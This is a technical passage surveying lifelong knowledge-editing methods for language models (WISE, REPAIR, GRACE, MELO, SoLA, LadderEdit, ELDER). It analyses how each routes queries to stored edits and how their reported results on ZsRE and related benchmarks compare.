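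At 3,000 edits, the largest gap identified the correct memory only about 60% of the time. How bad this is depends on the number of memories, as random choice would be right 33% of the time with three and 17% with six. It is also surprising that so many wrong choices cost only 14 points of reliability. If correctly routed questions had the perfect-routing accuracy of 0.75, the misrouted ones must have scored about 0.40 to produce the overall 0.61:

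0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.61

The same calculation for rewordings also gives 0.40. That is close to the 0.36 the unedited model scored on ZsRE, so using the wrong memory seems to leave the model about as accurate as before editing. On a dataset of facts the model does not know at all, misrouted questions might score near zero, and the same router would give a reliability of about 0.45.

### Replaying earlier edits

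In their NeurIPS 2024 presentation, Wang and colleagues call retrieval accuracy the bottleneck of WISE-Retrieve. Their remedy is to replay earlier edits while training a new memory. For an edit x_m from an earlier memory, they add another term to the margin loss of the new memory i:

L_memo = max(0, Δ_i(x_m) − α)

With α = 5, the term penalises the new memory whenever an old edit scores above 5 in it. The old edits serve as unrelated inputs that are much harder to distinguish from the new edits than random text is, because they come from the same kind of question.

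Replay raised the share of correct routing choices at 3,000 edits from about 60% to nearly 88%. Wang and colleagues report that the average of reliability and generalization rose by 8.39%. If they mean percentage points, replay closed about two thirds of the gap to the score expected with perfect routing. If they mean a relative increase, it closed a little over a third. The percentage-point reading fits better with the estimate that misrouted questions score 0.40, which implies a rise of about 9 points.

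Replay only protects earlier edits from later memories. While training memory 3, WISE can lower that memory's scores on the edits in memory 1. But memory 1 finished training before the edits in memory 3 existed, so nothing keeps its scores on them low. Replay also requires storing the text of old edits, which basic WISE doesn't need after training.

A fact that changes twice is also difficult to route. Suppose memory 1 has an edit naming one prime minister, and memory 2 later receives an edit that answers the same question with the successor's name. The margin loss pushes the question's score in memory 2 above 20 because it is a new edit, while replay pushes the same score below 5 because it is also an old one. A deployed system would have to remove superseded edits from the replay set, and even then memory 1 might score higher and return the old name.

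### What REPAIR changes

REPAIR keeps WISE's activation gap, margin loss, and random masks. It changes which edits train together, what happens to edits that fail, and how the shards merge.

WISE assigns edits to shards in order of arrival, so similar edits can end up in different memories. REPAIR puts each new edit in the shard where it already has the largest gap. The router uses the same rule at inference, so each edit is stored in the shard the router was already likely to choose for it. A possible drawback is that a shard with large gaps will receive more edits, which may make its gaps larger still.

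REPAIR also trains similar edits together. It starts a batch with the edit most similar to the others, measured by the cosine of their feature vectors, and adds that edit's nearest neighbours. An extra loss then pulls the batch's features towards those of the first edit. Edits that don't fit return to a pool for regrouping. To check the features, the REPAIR team measured an average cosine of 0.68 between ZsRE edits and 0.44 between ZsRE edits and passages from the hallucination dataset. The features therefore separate two very different kinds of text, which is much easier than telling apart questions about two islands.

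REPAIR's error feedback puts each edit that fails its check into an error pool and counts the failure against the shard with the largest gap for that edit. When the pool grows too large or a shard's error rate passes a limit, REPAIR resets the worst shard to the original matrix plus random noise, gives it a new mask, and retrains on edits from the pool.

Because REPAIR assigns failures by gap, a routing error can lead it to remove the wrong shard. If shard A stores an edit but the question about it is routed to shard B, the failure counts against B. This makes sense if B's gaps are generally too large, but not if A never learned the edit strongly enough. In the published algorithm, the retraining pool contains only failed edits, so retraining does not restore the edits that the removed shard was getting right.

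For merging, REPAIR gives each shard a weight that depends on its average training loss L_i:

w_i = exp(−αL_i) / Σ_j exp(−αL_j)

This α is a sensitivity setting, unrelated to the α in the margin loss. With α = 1 and losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Where the shards' changes have the same sign, REPAIR adds them in these proportions. Where the signs differ, it keeps the change with the largest product of weight and size. Changes of 0.3 and −0.5 have products of 0.22 and 0.13, so REPAIR keeps 0.3, while TIES would have kept −0.5. The published training algorithm ends with this merge, but the inference algorithm still chooses among separate shards, so it is unclear whether the results came from merged or separate shards.

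*REPAIR* reports a large improvement over WISE on all three metrics after 1,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3-8B. But Fang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *REPAIR*, later ran WISE on the same model family and benchmark and got much better results for it than *REPAIR* had reported, especially in locality.

| Model and editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, WISE as run for REPAIR | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
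| LLaMA-3-8B, WISE as run by Fang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, REPAIR | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE as run for REPAIR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE as run by Fang and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REPAIR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Changing the baseline roughly halves REPAIR's advantage in reliability and generalization. Its effect on locality goes from a gain to a loss on LLaMA-3-8B and from a loss to a gain on Qwen2.5-7B. The locality comparison therefore depends more on how WISE was run than on what REPAIR changed.

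In the grouping ablation on Qwen2.5, batching similar edits together instead of mixing them raised locality from 29.4% to 42.5% but lowered accuracy on the edited questions from 43.5% to 23.1%. Accuracy fell by more than locality rose. All four figures are far below REPAIR's main results on that model, so the ablation must have used a different setup, and the size of the trade-off may differ in the main setup.

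A second test varied the threshold for filtering out errors. Locality was 54% at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, 72% at 0.3 and 95% at 0.4, and it stayed above 99% from 0.5 to 0.9. Accuracy on the edited questions was 55% throughout that upper range, so the threshold needs little tuning within it. *REPAIR* also compares its components and finds pruning and error feedback more useful for small numbers of edits, and grouping and the batch loss more useful for large ones.

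The most direct evidence about routing is a plot of activation gaps for 1,550 WikiBigEdit edits on LLaMA-3. With the margin loss alone, the gaps for edited, reworded and unrelated questions overlapped, but REPAIR's additions separated them clearly. The plot helps show whether a question belongs in any side memory, but not how often the largest gap picks the correct shard. REPAIR's results include no perfect-routing test like the one for WISE-Retrieve, so its higher reliability could come from better routing or from retraining the edits that failed. Retraining also slows REPAIR, which makes 0.8 to 0.9 edits per minute over long runs, about half the rate of WISE.

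## How do GRACE and MELO find the right stored edit?

GRACE and MELO store a key for each edit or group of edits and compare every new input with those keys. A match identifies particular stored edits, which WISE's activation gap cannot do. GRACE's side memory is a table of vectors, while MELO's is a set of LoRA blocks.

### GRACE's codebook

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a table, which they call a codebook, to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has four parts:

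- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model got a question wrong.
- The value is a vector of the same kind as the layer's output. GRACE trains it for 100 gradient steps, so that the layers above turn it into the right answer.
- The deferral radius ε sets how close a query must come to the key to count as a match.
- The label is the target answer, which GRACE needs when later edits land nearby.

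For a new input, GRACE takes the hidden state h that enters the layer and finds the nearest key k_i by Euclidean distance. The layer's output is then

v_i if ||h − k_i||₂ < ε_i, and f^l(h) otherwise,

where f^l is the original layer. A match discards whatever the layer would have computed, so every input that matches an entry gets the same vector. In GPT-style models GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

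GRACE checks only the radius of the nearest key. A query well inside one key's large radius therefore goes to the main memory if it is slightly closer to a second key but outside that key's small radius.

The search is fast. On a small T5 model, inference took 1.32 times as long with GRACE as without it, and the time did not rise as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys at once.

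### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

Suppose an edit arrives with hidden state h and answer y, and the nearest existing key k_i is at distance d from h. Let ε_0 be the starting radius, the only setting GRACE's rules require.

- Add: if d > ε_i + ε_0, the new entry's radius would not overlap the old one's. GRACE creates an entry with key h and radius ε_0.
- Expand: if they would overlap and the answers are the same, GRACE creates no entry and enlarges ε_i to cover the new question.
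- Split: if they would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two regions just touch.

Hartvigsen and colleagues describe expansion in two ways. In their text, the radius grows just enough to include the new question, while in their pseudocode it grows by ε_0, which is usually more than needed. If ε_i and ε_0 are both 2 and the new question is at distance 2.5, the radius becomes 2.5 under the text's rule and 4 under the pseudocode's. The larger radius will match more rewordings but also more unrelated questions.

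Real keys have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two, which are enough to show how the rules work. The starting radius is 2, and it expands as described in the text.

| Edit | Answer | Hidden state | Rule | Codebook afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South America | (0, 0) | Add | Key (0, 0) with radius 2 |
| 2 | South America | (3, 0) | Expand | Key (0, 0) with radius 3 |
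| 3 | Africa | (5, 0) | Split | Keys (0, 0) and (5, 0), each with radius 2.5 |

The split breaks edit 2. Its question is at (3, 0), 3 away from the South America key but only 2 from the Africa key, so the model now answers "Africa". GRACE never stored a key for edit 2 because the expansion covered its question at the time.

Expansion saves a lot of space when answers repeat. On ZsRE, GRACE made 1,000 edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model with 137 entries. The model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the edited questions and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on questions from its original test set. In a test on GPT2-XL, the targets were whole sentences, so almost no edits could share an entry, and 1,392 edits took 1,341 entries.

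Hartvigsen and colleagues also tried replacing the nearest-key search with soft attention, which blends stored values instead of picking one. That version scored 0.27 on the edited ZsRE questions and 0.25 on the original test set, so picking a single value seems to matter a lot.

### MELO's clusters and LoRA blocks

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps GRACE's distances and radii but uses them to retrieve LoRA blocks. It trains a separate block on each batch of edits and loads the matching block into several layers of the model.

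The blocks are slices of one larger pair of matrices, B and A. If each block has rank p, training on batch t changes only columns (t − 1)p + 1 to tp of B and the same-numbered rows of A. With p = 2, the setting for T5, the first batch uses columns 1 and 2, and the second uses columns 3 and 4. Training on a new batch can't overwrite an earlier batch's block, so any forgetting must come from the lookup.

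Unlike GRACE, MELO stores a key for every edit, along with the number of the block that holds it. It groups nearby keys with the same answer into clusters. A cluster's centre is the average of its keys, and each cluster has a radius. A lookup goes as follows:

1. Find the cluster whose centre is nearest to the query.
2. If the query lies outside that cluster's radius, load no block, so that the original weights answer.
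3. Otherwise, find the nearest key within the cluster and load the block whose number is stored with it.

MELO takes its keys from a layer below all the blocks, because it has to finish the lookup before the first block runs.

MELO builds clusters by rules similar to GRACE's. Let d now be the distance from a new key to the nearest centre, R that cluster's radius, and R_0 the starting radius. MELO adds a new cluster if d > R + R_0. If d lies between R and R + R_0 and the answers agree, MELO expands the radius to d and puts the key in the cluster. If the answers differ, MELO shrinks the old cluster, creates a new one of radius d/2 around the new key, and removes from the index any earlier edits that the old cluster no longer covers.

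MELO's conflict rule doesn't specify how far the old cluster shrinks, so the example below uses d/2, as in GRACE. The first three edits and the starting radius of 2 are the same as before.

| Edit | Answer | Key | d | Rule | Change to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South America | (0, 0) | none | Add | Cluster A: centre (0, 0), radius 2 |
| 2 | South America | (3, 0) | 3 | Expand | A: centre (1.5, 0), radius 3 |
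| 3 | Africa | (5, 0) | 3.5 | Conflict | A: radius 1.75. New cluster B: centre (5, 0), radius 1.75 |
| 4 | South America | (1.5, 3.6) | 3.6 | Expand | A: centre (1.5, 1.2), radius 3.6 |
| 5 | Europe | (1.5, 11.2) | 10 | Add | New cluster C: centre (1.5, 11.2), radius 2 |
| 6 | Asia | (−2.5, 1.2) | 4 | Conflict | A: radius 2. New cluster D: centre (−2.5, 1.2), radius 2 |

After edit 3, MELO still finds edit 2, which GRACE lost. The centre of A has moved to (1.5, 0), so the question at (3, 0) is closer to A (1.5 away) than to B (2 away).

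Edit 6 shrinks A to a radius of 2, so MELO removes edit 4's key, which is 2.4 from the centre. The LoRA block trained on edit 4 still contains the correction, but a user who asks the exact edited question gets the original model's answer. Edits 1 and 2 stay just inside the radius, at a distance of about 1.92.

A rewording of edit 2 at (2.5, 0.5) is about 1.2 from the centre of A, inside the radius. The nearest key in A is (3, 0), so MELO still loads the block for edit 2.

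### MELO's results and the starting radius

On ZsRE with T5-Small, MELO did slightly better than GRACE on every measure.

| Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| MELO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

All three are F1 scores. Locality in this table is the score on questions from Natural Questions, a separate set on which the unedited model also scored 0.72. MELO's 0.72 therefore means editing caused no measurable loss, not that 28% of unrelated answers changed.

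MELO's lead was larger on a task where BERT sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. MELO scored 0.92 on edited documents and 0.96 on the others, while GRACE scored 0.82 and 0.81.

MELO also made edits about 50 times as fast, since it trains them in batches of 100. Yu, Chen and colleagues report that it adds fewer parameters too, 0.12 million against GRACE's 0.51 million for 1,000 edits, but that comparison is less convincing. It counts one trained vector per edit for GRACE, although GRACE needed only 137 entries with about 70,000 trained numbers, and it leaves out the keys that MELO has to store.

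Yu, Chen and colleagues tried starting radii of 50, 75 and 100 on ZsRE. Larger radii produced fewer clusters, which reduces the computation needed for search, but also led to more conflicts and more forgotten edits. They settled on 75 for T5-Small, but used 10 for T5-Large and 1 for both BERT and GPT2-XL, so a radius that suits one model is a poor guide for another.

GRACE has a similar trade-off. In a run of 3,000 edits, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a larger starting radius helped GRACE handle unseen rewordings and kept the codebook small, but somewhat worsened its answers to unrelated questions.

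### Why the success did not carry over to decoder-only models

T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole question before a separate decoder writes the answer. LLaMA, Mistral and most current language models have only a decoder. On these models, GRACE usually produces the edited answer when given the original question, but rarely when the question is reworded. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.93, a generalization of 0.08 and a locality of 1.00.

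To find out why, they traced GRACE's radii over 15 edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Conflicts shrank the radii exponentially, until rewordings fell outside them. Wang and colleagues tried starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and generalization was low with all four.

GRACE's splitting rule explains why a huge starting radius doesn't help. Take two new entries with different answers and keys a distance d apart. If the starting radius ε_0 is less than d/2, they don't overlap and both keep it. Otherwise GRACE splits them and both get d/2. Either way, each ends up with the radius

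min(ε_0, d/2).

If the keys are 20 apart, starting radii of 10 and 500 both give a final radius of 10. The starting value makes no difference once it exceeds half the distance between conflicting edits. A radius that starts at 500 can therefore shrink most of the way at the entry's first conflict.

The formula also suggests that shrinkage is only part of the problem. A radius of d/2 would be large enough if a rewording were much closer to its own edit than other edits were, so a rewording that still misses must be more than half as far away as a question about something else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last token's hidden state in a decoder-only model is a poor measure of meaning, which would mean the problem lies in the keys.

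Their results for a single edit also support this. A single edit has no other edits to conflict with, so its radius never shrinks. Yet GRACE's generalization score on LLaMA-2-7B was only 0.36, the same as the unedited model's score on the dataset. Rewordings apparently fell outside the key's radius from the start.

The later fall to 0.08 is harder to explain. A missed match sends the question to the main memory, which should keep the score near 0.36 regardless of the number of edits. Some rewordings may have retrieved the value of a different edit, which would make their answers worse than with no edit. Recording which entry each rewording retrieved would show whether this happened.

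Apart from the model, the tests also differ in how many wordings of each fact the editor sees. In the MELO experiments, and in GRACE's own test of generalization, the researchers split the rewordings of each ZsRE question into two groups, made edits with one group and tested on the other. An editor could therefore see several wordings of a question and expand its radius to cover them. Wang and colleagues gave each editor only one wording per fact. The high generality on T5 thus comes partly from an easier test, and running T5 with one wording per fact would show how much.

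The weakness also did not show up in the early work on GPT2-XL, a decoder-only model. GRACE and MELO both did well at correcting sentences in generated biographies, but the task included no rewordings.

More recent tests confirm GRACE's pattern. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that after 2,000 edits, GRACE had the best locality of the editors compared but generalized poorly to rewordings. Yu, Qiu and colleagues ran GRACE and MELO on LLaMA-3-8B with ZsRE in their LadderEdit experiments.

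| Edits | GRACE reliability | GRACE generalization | MELO reliability | MELO generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

GRACE's locality stayed at 1.00, while MELO's fell from 0.96 to 0.89. GRACE's scores on rewordings were much lower on two other models, falling to 0.01 on Mistral-7B and 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B after 2,000 edits.

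MELO fails differently. Its scores on rewordings stay within about seven points of its scores on the edited questions, but both decline steadily. Either edits dropping out of the index or queries matching the wrong block would produce this pattern.

In the same experiments, when each edit had its own LoRA adapter and the right adapter was supplied for every question, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.95 and generalization was 0.91. MELO scored 0.66 and 0.59. If MELO's blocks were trained as well as those adapters, its lookup lowered both scores by roughly 0.3. That assumption is plausible because Yu, Qiu and colleagues list the same storage for MELO as for one full adapter per edit, but they did not test it.

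### SoLA: frozen keys and edits that can be undone

Whenever MELO adds a key to a cluster, the cluster's centre moves, and a question that used to match one cluster may then match another or none. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues measured this on the Supreme Court task. When the centres moved more often, more questions retrieved a block other than the one MELO had assigned them, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents. But they varied the number of moves by changing the cluster radius, so the radius itself may account for some of the mismatches.

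Their own editor, SoLA, has no clusters. It trains a separate LoRA module for each editing task and stores the last token's hidden state for each example as a key. After that, neither the module nor its keys change. For a query q, SoLA finds the nearest key and applies

the module linked to k_m if dist(q, k_m) < 0.01, and the original weights otherwise.

The first edited layer makes this decision, and the later edited layers follow it, so all of them use the same module.

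An operator undoes an edit by deleting its key. In a demonstration on ZsRE, Luo and colleagues deleted the keys of four edits, and the model went back to its original wrong answer for each one. A fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked.

SoLA is presented as the first reversible editing method, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that GRACE's edits can "easily be undone". SoLA does undo edits more cleanly. Deleting a GRACE entry doesn't restore the radius of a neighbour that it shrank, and deleting an expanded entry may remove several edits at once. In SoLA, deleting a key doesn't affect the other keys or their threshold. An edit made with several wordings has several keys, and undoing it means deleting them all.

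SoLA's scores are slightly higher than MELO's. On ZsRE with T5-Small it scored 0.99 on edited questions and 0.73 on unrelated ones, against 0.98 and 0.72. On the Supreme Court documents the figures were 0.95 and 0.97, against 0.92 and 0.96. (The published table appears to have these two column headings swapped, because its GRACE figures are the reverse of those in the original GRACE results.)

None of those scores tests reworded questions. The main evidence on rewording is a plot of five ZsRE questions, in which each question's hidden state lies near those of its rewordings and apart from the other four groups. Five questions is a very small sample, and rewordings that look near on the plot may still be too far away to match. SoLA's threshold is 0.01, while MELO's starting radius on the same T5 model is 75, with keys from an adjacent part of the encoder. If SoLA also uses Euclidean distance,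 a query would have to be almost identical to the stored question to match. Such a tight threshold makes false matches very unlikely, but it probably sends most rewordings to the main memory.

Luo and colleagues also tested SoLA on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it reproduced the edited texts almost perfectly. GRACE, which is poor at recognising rewordings, did the same in most of those tests, so the result doesn't show that SoLA's keys can recognise rewordings.

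### LadderEdit and retrieval from outside the model

Keeping a separate LoRA adapter for every edit takes a lot of space. Yu, Qiu and colleagues designed LadderEdit (October 2026) to use less space, and left the choice of router open.

LadderEdit first trains a full adapter for the edit. It then splits the adapter's weight change into singular directions and keeps only the r strongest. A formula predicts the smallest safe r from the share of the change that would be lost and the margin by which the full adapter passed its tests. LadderEdit then tests the compressed adapter on the edited question, some rewordings and some unrelated questions, and raises r one step at a time if the adapter fails. For 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, this cut storage from 101 GB to 19 GB.

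When given the right adapter, LadderEdit scored 0.94 for reliability, 0.89 for generalization and 1.00 for locality after 2,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B. After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, its scores were 0.75, 0.84 and 0.98. In the same test, GRACE and MELO had to retrieve the stored edits without being given the right one. GRACE scored 0.99, 0.28 and 1.00, and MELO scored 0.45, 0.40 and 0.85.

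In a smaller experiment, Yu, Qiu and colleagues did add a real lookup using sentence encoders, separate models that turn a text into a single vector meant to capture its meaning. One encoder, in the style of the retriever Contriever, was trained on edit prompts. The table gives LadderEdit's scores after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B.

| How the adapter is chosen | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
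|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the experimenters | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Contriever-style encoder | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| E5-large encoder | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MPNet encoder, not trained for this task | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Even with the untrained encoder, the model answered 81% of the rewordings correctly, compared with 37% for GRACE and 59% for MELO on the same model with the same number of edits. The adapters differ as well as the lookups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lookup, but it supports the view that the edited model's own hidden states make poor keys, at least as GRACE and MELO use them.

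The 5 to 10 point drop in reliability is odd. An edited question should match its own stored text exactly, so a text encoder should find the right adapter nearly every time. Several edits may have had nearly identical questions, or the stored vectors may have come from something other than the exact question.

A router has to decide whether to load an adapter and, if so, which one. These encoders also make only the second decision, so they select an adapter even for an unrelated question. Locality stays high on ZsRE because a wrongly loaded adapter seldom changes the answer to a typical locality question. WikiBigEdit's unrelated questions closely resemble the edits, so a wrong adapter would probably do more harm there, and the system would need a threshold for loading no adapter.

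## Does a learned mixture-of-LoRA router handle rewording better?

GRACE and MELO draw a boundary around each key or cluster, using distance measures and radii that people set by hand. A slight change of wording can move an input across a boundary and give it an entirely different adapter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhance Lifelong Model Editing with Continuous Data-Adapter Association* that this is why stored-key lookups fail on rewordings. For example, the Berkner Island question might load the right LoRA block while its rewording loads an unrelated block or none.

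The editor ELDER replaces the lookup with a small trained network that mixes a fixed set of shared LoRA blocks. The network is meant to give a question and its rewordings similar mixtures, and to change the mixture only slightly when the input changes slightly.

### Scoring and mixing shared blocks

ELDER puts N LoRA blocks and a router in each of several feed-forward layers. The router is a single linear layer. It reads x, the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and gives each block a score:

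s(x) = softmax(W_r · x)

W_r has one row per block, and the softmax turns the N results into positive weights that sum to 1. ELDER keeps the k blocks with the highest scores and adds their weighted sum to the frozen matrix:

ΔW = Σ s_i(x) · B_i A_i, summed over the top k blocks.

All tokens in the prompt use the same ΔW, because Li and colleagues treat the whole prompt as one piece of knowledge.

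In the published settings, k is 2 and each of six layers has four blocks of rank 8. ELDER therefore has 24 blocks however many edits it makes, whereas MELO trains a new block for every batch. ELDER distinguishes edits by their combination of blocks. There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four, so six layers allow 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. The drawback is that edits share blocks. Each edit trains 12 of the 24, so about half of all later edits will retrain any given block.

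### The guided loss

Training on the answers alone would not necessarily teach the router that two wordings belong together. Before training, ELDER therefore assigns each fact a random choice of k blocks in every layer, and all the training examples of that fact share the assignment. If A is the set of assigned blocks, with (i, j) standing for block j in layer i, the guided loss is

L_guide = Σ −log s_{i,j}, summed over the pairs in A,

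and ELDER trains on L_model + λ · L_guide, where L_model is the ordinary loss on the answer and λ is 0.01. The loss falls as the router gives the assigned blocks higher scores. Because the assignments are random, two questions about different islands can end up with quite different blocks, which should reduce interference between them.

With k = 2, the guided loss can't reach zero, because the two assigned scores come from the same softmax and can't both be 1. It is lowest when each is 0.5, so it pushes the two blocks towards equal weights. This could help, because *ReMix* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with mixtures of LoRA blocks, found that learned routing weights often collapse onto a single block even when k is greater than 1. It is unknown whether a λ of 0.01 is strong enough to prevent this in ELDER.

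### Choosing between main and side memory

The router's scores sum to 1 even for a question unrelated to any edit, so ELDER needs a separate rule for when to use the main memory. It writes each layer's choice as N bits, with a 1 for each chosen block, and joins the bits from all layers into one allocation code. During editing, it stores the code of every edited input. For a new input, it counts the bits that differ between the input's code and each stored code (the Hamming distance). If the smallest distance is below a threshold ε, ELDER uses the LoRA blocks. Otherwise, it uses the original model. ELDER makes this decision before the first layer that contains LoRA blocks.

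The stored codes affect only this yes-or-no decision. An input that passes uses the blocks its own scores selected, even if the nearest stored edit used different ones.

In an example with two layers of four blocks each, k = 1 and ε = 4, ELDER assigns the Berkner Island question block 2 in layer 1 and block 4 in layer 2. After training, the question's scores might be (0.05, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05) in layer 1 and (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70) in layer 2. ELDER then adds 0.80 times block 2's update in layer 1 and 0.70 times block 4's update in layer 2, and the guided loss is −ln 0.80 − ln 0.70 = 0.58.

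| Input | Blocks chosen | Allocation code | Smallest distance | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkner Island edit | 2, 4 | 0100 0001 | 0 | Side |
| A second, unrelated edit | 1, 3 | 1000 0010 | 0 | Side |
| Close rewording of the first | 2, 4 | 0100 0001 | 0 | Side |
| Looser rewording of the first | 2, 3 | 0100 0010 | 2 | Side |
| Golden boot question | 3, 1 | 0010 1000 | 4 | Main |

The looser rewording scored (0.05, 0.05, 0.46, 0.44) in layer 2, so block 3 ranked just above block 4. The rewording still reaches the side memory, but its layer 2 update comes from block 3, which was trained on the other edit.

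In this example, an input passes if it shares at least one block with any stored edit, so 12 of the 16 possible codes pass with only two edits stored. The published settings have the same problem. With two of four blocks chosen in six layers, a randomly assigned code differs from any given input's code by 12 bits on average, and Li and colleagues set ε to 12. About 36% of random codes are closer than that. With ten stored edits, about 99% of inputs would be closer than 12 bits to at least one stored code. With 1,000, more than 99% of all possible codes would lie within 4 bits of a stored one. If the routers reproduced their random assignments, the editor would almost never use the main memory.

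Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 while tuning, but they don't report the results or a test with the rule switched off. Their direct evidence is a plot of allocation codes for five edits, their rewordings and twenty unrelated questions. Rewordings had similar codes to their edits, and the unrelated questions were separate from all five groups. The codes of real edits may therefore fill only part of the available space, which would make the threshold more selective than the random calculation implies. But an unrelated question is much more likely to have a code close to an edit's when there are 1,000 edits instead of five.

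The other evidence comes from eight general tasks, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. The average score over both models and both editing datasets was 31.1 with ELDER and 31.2 before editing, so the edits did little overall harm, but some task inputs seem to have reached the LoRA blocks. After ZsRE edits to GPT2-XL, ELDER's scores differed from the unedited model's on six of the eight tasks, by up to 1.4 points, while GRACE's scores matched on all eight. On LLaMA-2-7B, ELDER's score for recognising named entities fell from 14.7 to 9.7, while GRACE's stayed at 14.7.

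### Results in 2024 and in later tests

Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits in each setting. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows ELDER's generalization without the guided loss.

| Dataset and model | GRACE reliability | GRACE generalization | ELDER reliability | ELDER generalization | No guided loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, GPT2-XL | 96.8 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 92.5 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA-2-7B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
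| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 88.9 | 76.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA-2-7B | 77.7 | 63.4 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 85.2 |

MELO's generalization on CounterFact was 49% with GPT2-XL and 36% with LLaMA-2-7B. The scoring appears to give no partial credit, because the unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.25% on ZsRE, compared with 36% in the WISE experiments. A rewording that isn't routed to its edit therefore scores almost zero, so these results reflect routing more closely than most generalization scores do.

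The guided loss adds three to six points, so ELDER keeps most of its lead over GRACE without it. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a standard load-balancing loss, which encourages a router to use all its blocks equally, generalization on CounterFact fell to 75% and 78%. They attribute the drop to the small batches used in lifelong editing, which poorly reflect how often the router uses each block overall.

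As in the earlier GRACE and MELO experiments, the editing data gave the router several wordings of each fact, which made the test easier. But GRACE had the same data and still failed on nearly every ZsRE rewording.

ELDER also edited faster than GRACE, taking 2.1 seconds per edit on LLaMA-2-7B compared with 7.5, and it added only about 3% to inference time. It reportedly trains 1.6 million parameters for LLaMA-2-7B and 3.2 million for GPT2-XL, but these figures may be swapped, since the published settings work out to about 3.0 million and 1.6 million, respectively.

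Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to ELDER. In their 2026 LadderEdit experiments, Yu, Qiu and colleagues ran ELDER with its own router on LLaMA-3-8B, using ZsRE.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

In the same experiments, ELDER handled rewordings better than GRACE but scored four or five points below MELO throughout. It also scored below MELO on CounterFact and, by a similar margin, after 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* also reports a lower score for ELDER than for MELO on Supreme Court documents in its SoLA experiments.

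These results contradict Li and colleagues' ranking of ELDER and MELO, perhaps partly because the base model and the wordings used for editing differed. ELDER increasingly fails on the edited questions themselves. Its scores on rewordings stayed within six points of its scores on those questions, which suggests that rewording is not its main weakness.

### How continuous is the association?

Softmax scores change smoothly with the input, but the set of top k blocks changes abruptly. When one block replaces another in that set, their scores are equal, and each is at most 1/(k + 1), because k + 1 blocks have scores at least that high and all the scores sum to at most 1. A swap can therefore move a weight of up to 1/2 from one block to another when k = 1, and up to 1/3 when k = 2. ELDER's jumps are smaller than MELO's, because MELO replaces the whole block when an input crosses from one cluster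 to another. ELDER's six routers also don't all have to switch at the same point. Using all four blocks for every input would remove these jumps, but every edit would then train every block.

The choice between main and side memory remains abrupt. One more swapped block can raise the distance from 10 to 12 and turn off the updates in all six layers at once. Rewordings should seldom cause this when many edits are stored, but only because the threshold is so loose that unrelated questions can also activate the updates.

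### How a trained router forgets

A new edit changes W_r, and ELDER neither replays old edits nor freezes the router. The code that an edited question produces can therefore move away from its stored code, which stays fixed, and the question may select blocks that were never trained on it. Li and colleagues didn't report how often this happens.

*LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) measured the problem in a simpler system with four experts in LLaMA-2-7B. Each expert is a whole feed-forward network rather than a LoRA block, and the router uses one at a time. Wang and Li made 1,000 ZsRE edits in 100 batches of ten. Nearly every edit worked immediately after its batch, but only about 60% still worked after the last batch, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero.

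To check the router, Wang and Li recorded which expert handled each input in training and in testing. The two usually matched when they trained all 1,000 edits as one batch, but rarely matched when the edits arrived in sequence. The architecture and data were the same, so training in sequence must have caused the mismatch. The mismatch doesn't account for all the forgetting, since later edits also overwrote the shared experts.

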